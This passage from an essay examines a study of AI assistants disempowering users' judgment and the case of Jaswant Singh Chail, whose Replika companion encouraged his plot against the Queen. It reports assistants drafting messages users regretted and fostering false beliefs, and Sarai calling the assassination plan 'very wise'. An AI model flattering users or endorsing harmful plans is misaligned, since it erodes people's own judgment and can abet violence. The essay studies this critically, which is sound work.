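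Since developers may train models on such approval, the researchers also tested a preference model (also called a reward model). They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over someone's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model score them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. So this model did little to discourage such replies, but it did not reward them as strongly as one would expect from users' ratings. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

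### Regret as evidence

In the actualised cases involving beliefs, people had come to accept conspiracy theories or imagined that someone secretly loved them, and some had ended relationships or confronted others as a result. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In the cases involving actions, people had sent messages that Claude drafted to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and many regretted it immediately. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

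Those reactions resemble alienation in Christman's later sense, since the users rejected the messages they had sent as foreign to them. But rejecting a message is different from rejecting the goal behind it. A man may regret the apology he sent his girlfriend and still want her back just as much.

The researchers detected no actualised distortion of value judgments in the December conversations, but they warn against treating this as evidence that none occurred. Their method detects harm only if the user recognises it and mentions it in the same conversation. A user might feel regret and never tell the assistant, or might not notice the harm for years, as happens to people who gradually lose themselves in a relationship. The researchers also could not find a single confirmed example to use in refining the classifier for this category. For the same reason, nobody had a good way to check the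 cases behind the low ratings for value judgments in the older feedback data.

A method that relies on regret misses any influence that wins the person over completely, as the brainwashing did with Beth.

### Which account of ownership the study uses

The study's definition of an authentic judgment is closest to Watson's among the philosophers' accounts. The researchers call a person's judgment authentic when it agrees with her values, by which they mean deep principles that guide her across many situations, not passing preferences. They do not ask, as Frankfurt does, whether she wants a particular desire to move her.

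They also add a historical element: people must discover their values for themselves. An assistant that replaces someone's value judgments with its own, even with good intentions, risks disempowering that person. Their forest example depends on pressure the person does not notice, which is close to Mele's worry.

The combination becomes unreliable when a conversation changes the person's values, because such a change passes the Watson-like part of the definition. A rater could call the change a distortion only by judging it against her earlier values, and that standard would also count against a change she had thought through carefully. The definition needs a theory of which changes in values are legitimate, which the study does not supply.

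Of the teacher's four histories, open discussion would probably be rated "none" under the rating instructions, because the assistant offers several perspectives and she decides. The requested change might also be rated "none", since she had already judged that nursing would suit her. Automatic praise would mostly fall outside the category for value judgments, which excludes cases where the assistant merely validates a user's own values. However, a confident claim that she is a born carer might still count as potential distortion of her beliefs. Under hidden sponsorship, Opus might detect that the assistant left out the drawbacks, but it could not detect the payment.

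### Handing over a judgment and having one implanted

In most conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, users asked for a verdict, such as whether they had behaved badly or whether a partner deserved another chance. They rarely objected to the answer. The study measures this delegation of judgment, which is different from the AI implanting a judgment in the user.

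A person who delegates knows she is delegating. Mele makes an exception even for bypassing that a person arranges for herself, and Dworkin's early theory allows a person to commit herself to obeying a convent's rules. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. Accepting a verdict about one case may also leave a person's values unchanged. If a woman asks whether she was selfish to miss her sister's wedding for work, and accepts an assistant's answer that she was, she may have relied on it to apply an idea of selfishness she already held, much as she might rely on a friend.

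Repeated delegation can nevertheless change what she values. One group of conversations concerned everyday choices, including spending, dating and career paths. According to the summary, users often adopted the assistant's moral vocabulary and the commitments it prescribed as their own standards, without reasoning about them independently. If that is accurate, they took on new standards as well as the assistant's verdicts. This is close to the actualised distortion that the other classifier did not find. But the researchers caution that such summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. The summary therefore justifies further investigation without establishing that users' standards changed.

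*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it requires that a person can also reset her goals. By this definition, a user who asks for a verdict every day but would reject one that struck her as absurd still has control. Some users in the study told Claude that they could no longer think for themselves. If that was literally true, they had a problem of competence that would affect all their goals, including those they had before they used an assistant.

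### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and told an officer that he was there to kill the Queen. That month he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. He pleaded guilty to three offences and was sentenced to nine years, beginning in a secure hospital. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the evidence in detail.

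Chail formed his goal before he started using the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he conceived the plan in early 2021, to give his life a purpose and to avenge the 1919 massacre in Amritsar. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family. In September he searched online for information about Christmas at Sandringham, one of the Queen's homes, and on 9 November he ordered the crossbow. He joined Replika on 2 December. Hilliard concluded that Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became psychotic, and that the idea was not itself a product of mental illness.

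According to Gizmodo, prosecutors claimed that Chail had not decided to act until he shared his thoughts with Sarai. His purchase of a crossbow makes that hard to believe, although a person can buy a weapon before deciding to use it. Chail may have had the desire for most of the year and formed the firm goal only later.

Sarai's replies mostly supported Chail. When he said he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it still loved him. When he said that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". Three days before the attack, it reassured him that he could go after his target earlier than planned. One psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to this encouragement. Another, who doubted that Chail was psychotic, agreed that the chatbot may have reinforced his intentions.

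The conversations also gave Chail a new motive. He came to believe that he and Sarai would be together after his death, and he told a psychiatrist that this was quite a big factor. But nobody can isolate what the app contributed, because he had experienced imaginary figures since childhood, identified one of them with Sarai, and said that they encouraged him too.

Sarai also influenced Chail against carrying out the plan. On 11 December, Sarai had written that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised that he was not a killer, and walked up to an officer. Hilliard accepted that Chail abandoned the plan after remembering Sarai's words.

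Sarai, the chatbot, influenced both Chail's persistence with the plot and his surrender. Blaming the chatbot for the plot and crediting the real Chail with the surrender may only reflect approval of the surrender, since studies of the "true self" find that people tend to credit someone's true self with whatever they approve of. A better reason to treat the two differently is that Sarai encouraged the plot by praising almost anything he proposed. He recalled the remark that influenced his surrender two weeks after reading it, away from the app, and connected it with his own belief that killing was wrong. Even this distinction is uncertain, because Hilliard found that he was psychotic by the morning he surrendered.

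On Mele's account, the chatbot could not have made Chail's original goal foreign to him, because it played no part in forming that goal. It might have made the goal harder to shed, but Chail did shed it. The answer is less clear on Frankfurt's account. Chail called the killing his purpose, but in his journal he also mocked himself for thinking he could do it and admitted that he was not a good person. Hilliard had to decide a different question, which was how responsible Chail was. He judged that Chail's responsibility was "still significant", but reduced the sentences because of Chail's mental disorder.

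### Life outside the chat

The court could see that the app had not given Chail his goal because it had his job applications, his searches and the order for the crossbow as well as his messages to Sarai. Someone who had only the messages might well conclude that the app did give him the goal, since he told her three days after joining that he was an assassin. The court still relied partly on his own accounts, which conflicted. At different times he traced the idea to primary school, to a family trip in 2018 and to early 2021, and he had written in his journal that he would remove the parts where he was lying.

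Sharma and colleagues had far less information about each user. They examined single conversations, so if the teacher had opened a new chat every evening, they would have rated each chat separately. A goal could grow by small steps over dozens of conversations without any of them looking unusual. A transcript also can't show what a question meant to the person who typed it. When the teacher asks "Should I become a nurse?", she may be handing over the decision, or she may have already made it and want to see how she feels about the answer.

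The study also doesn't show whether users endorsed their choices later. Those who regretted their messages often did so within minutes, while they still had the chat open. One of them may have been glad a month later that the relationship was over, but the study would still count the case as a distortion. Another user, who thanked the assistant for its advice on changing careers, may wish after two years that she had never asked, and the study would miss her case.

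The researchers recommend interviews and analysis of several conversations by the same user. Together these would come much closer to testing whether a goal is the user's own. The conversations would provide part of the history that Christman's later account requires a person to consider. An interviewer could ask the user about the rest, including who else she talked to and what she wanted before she opened the app.
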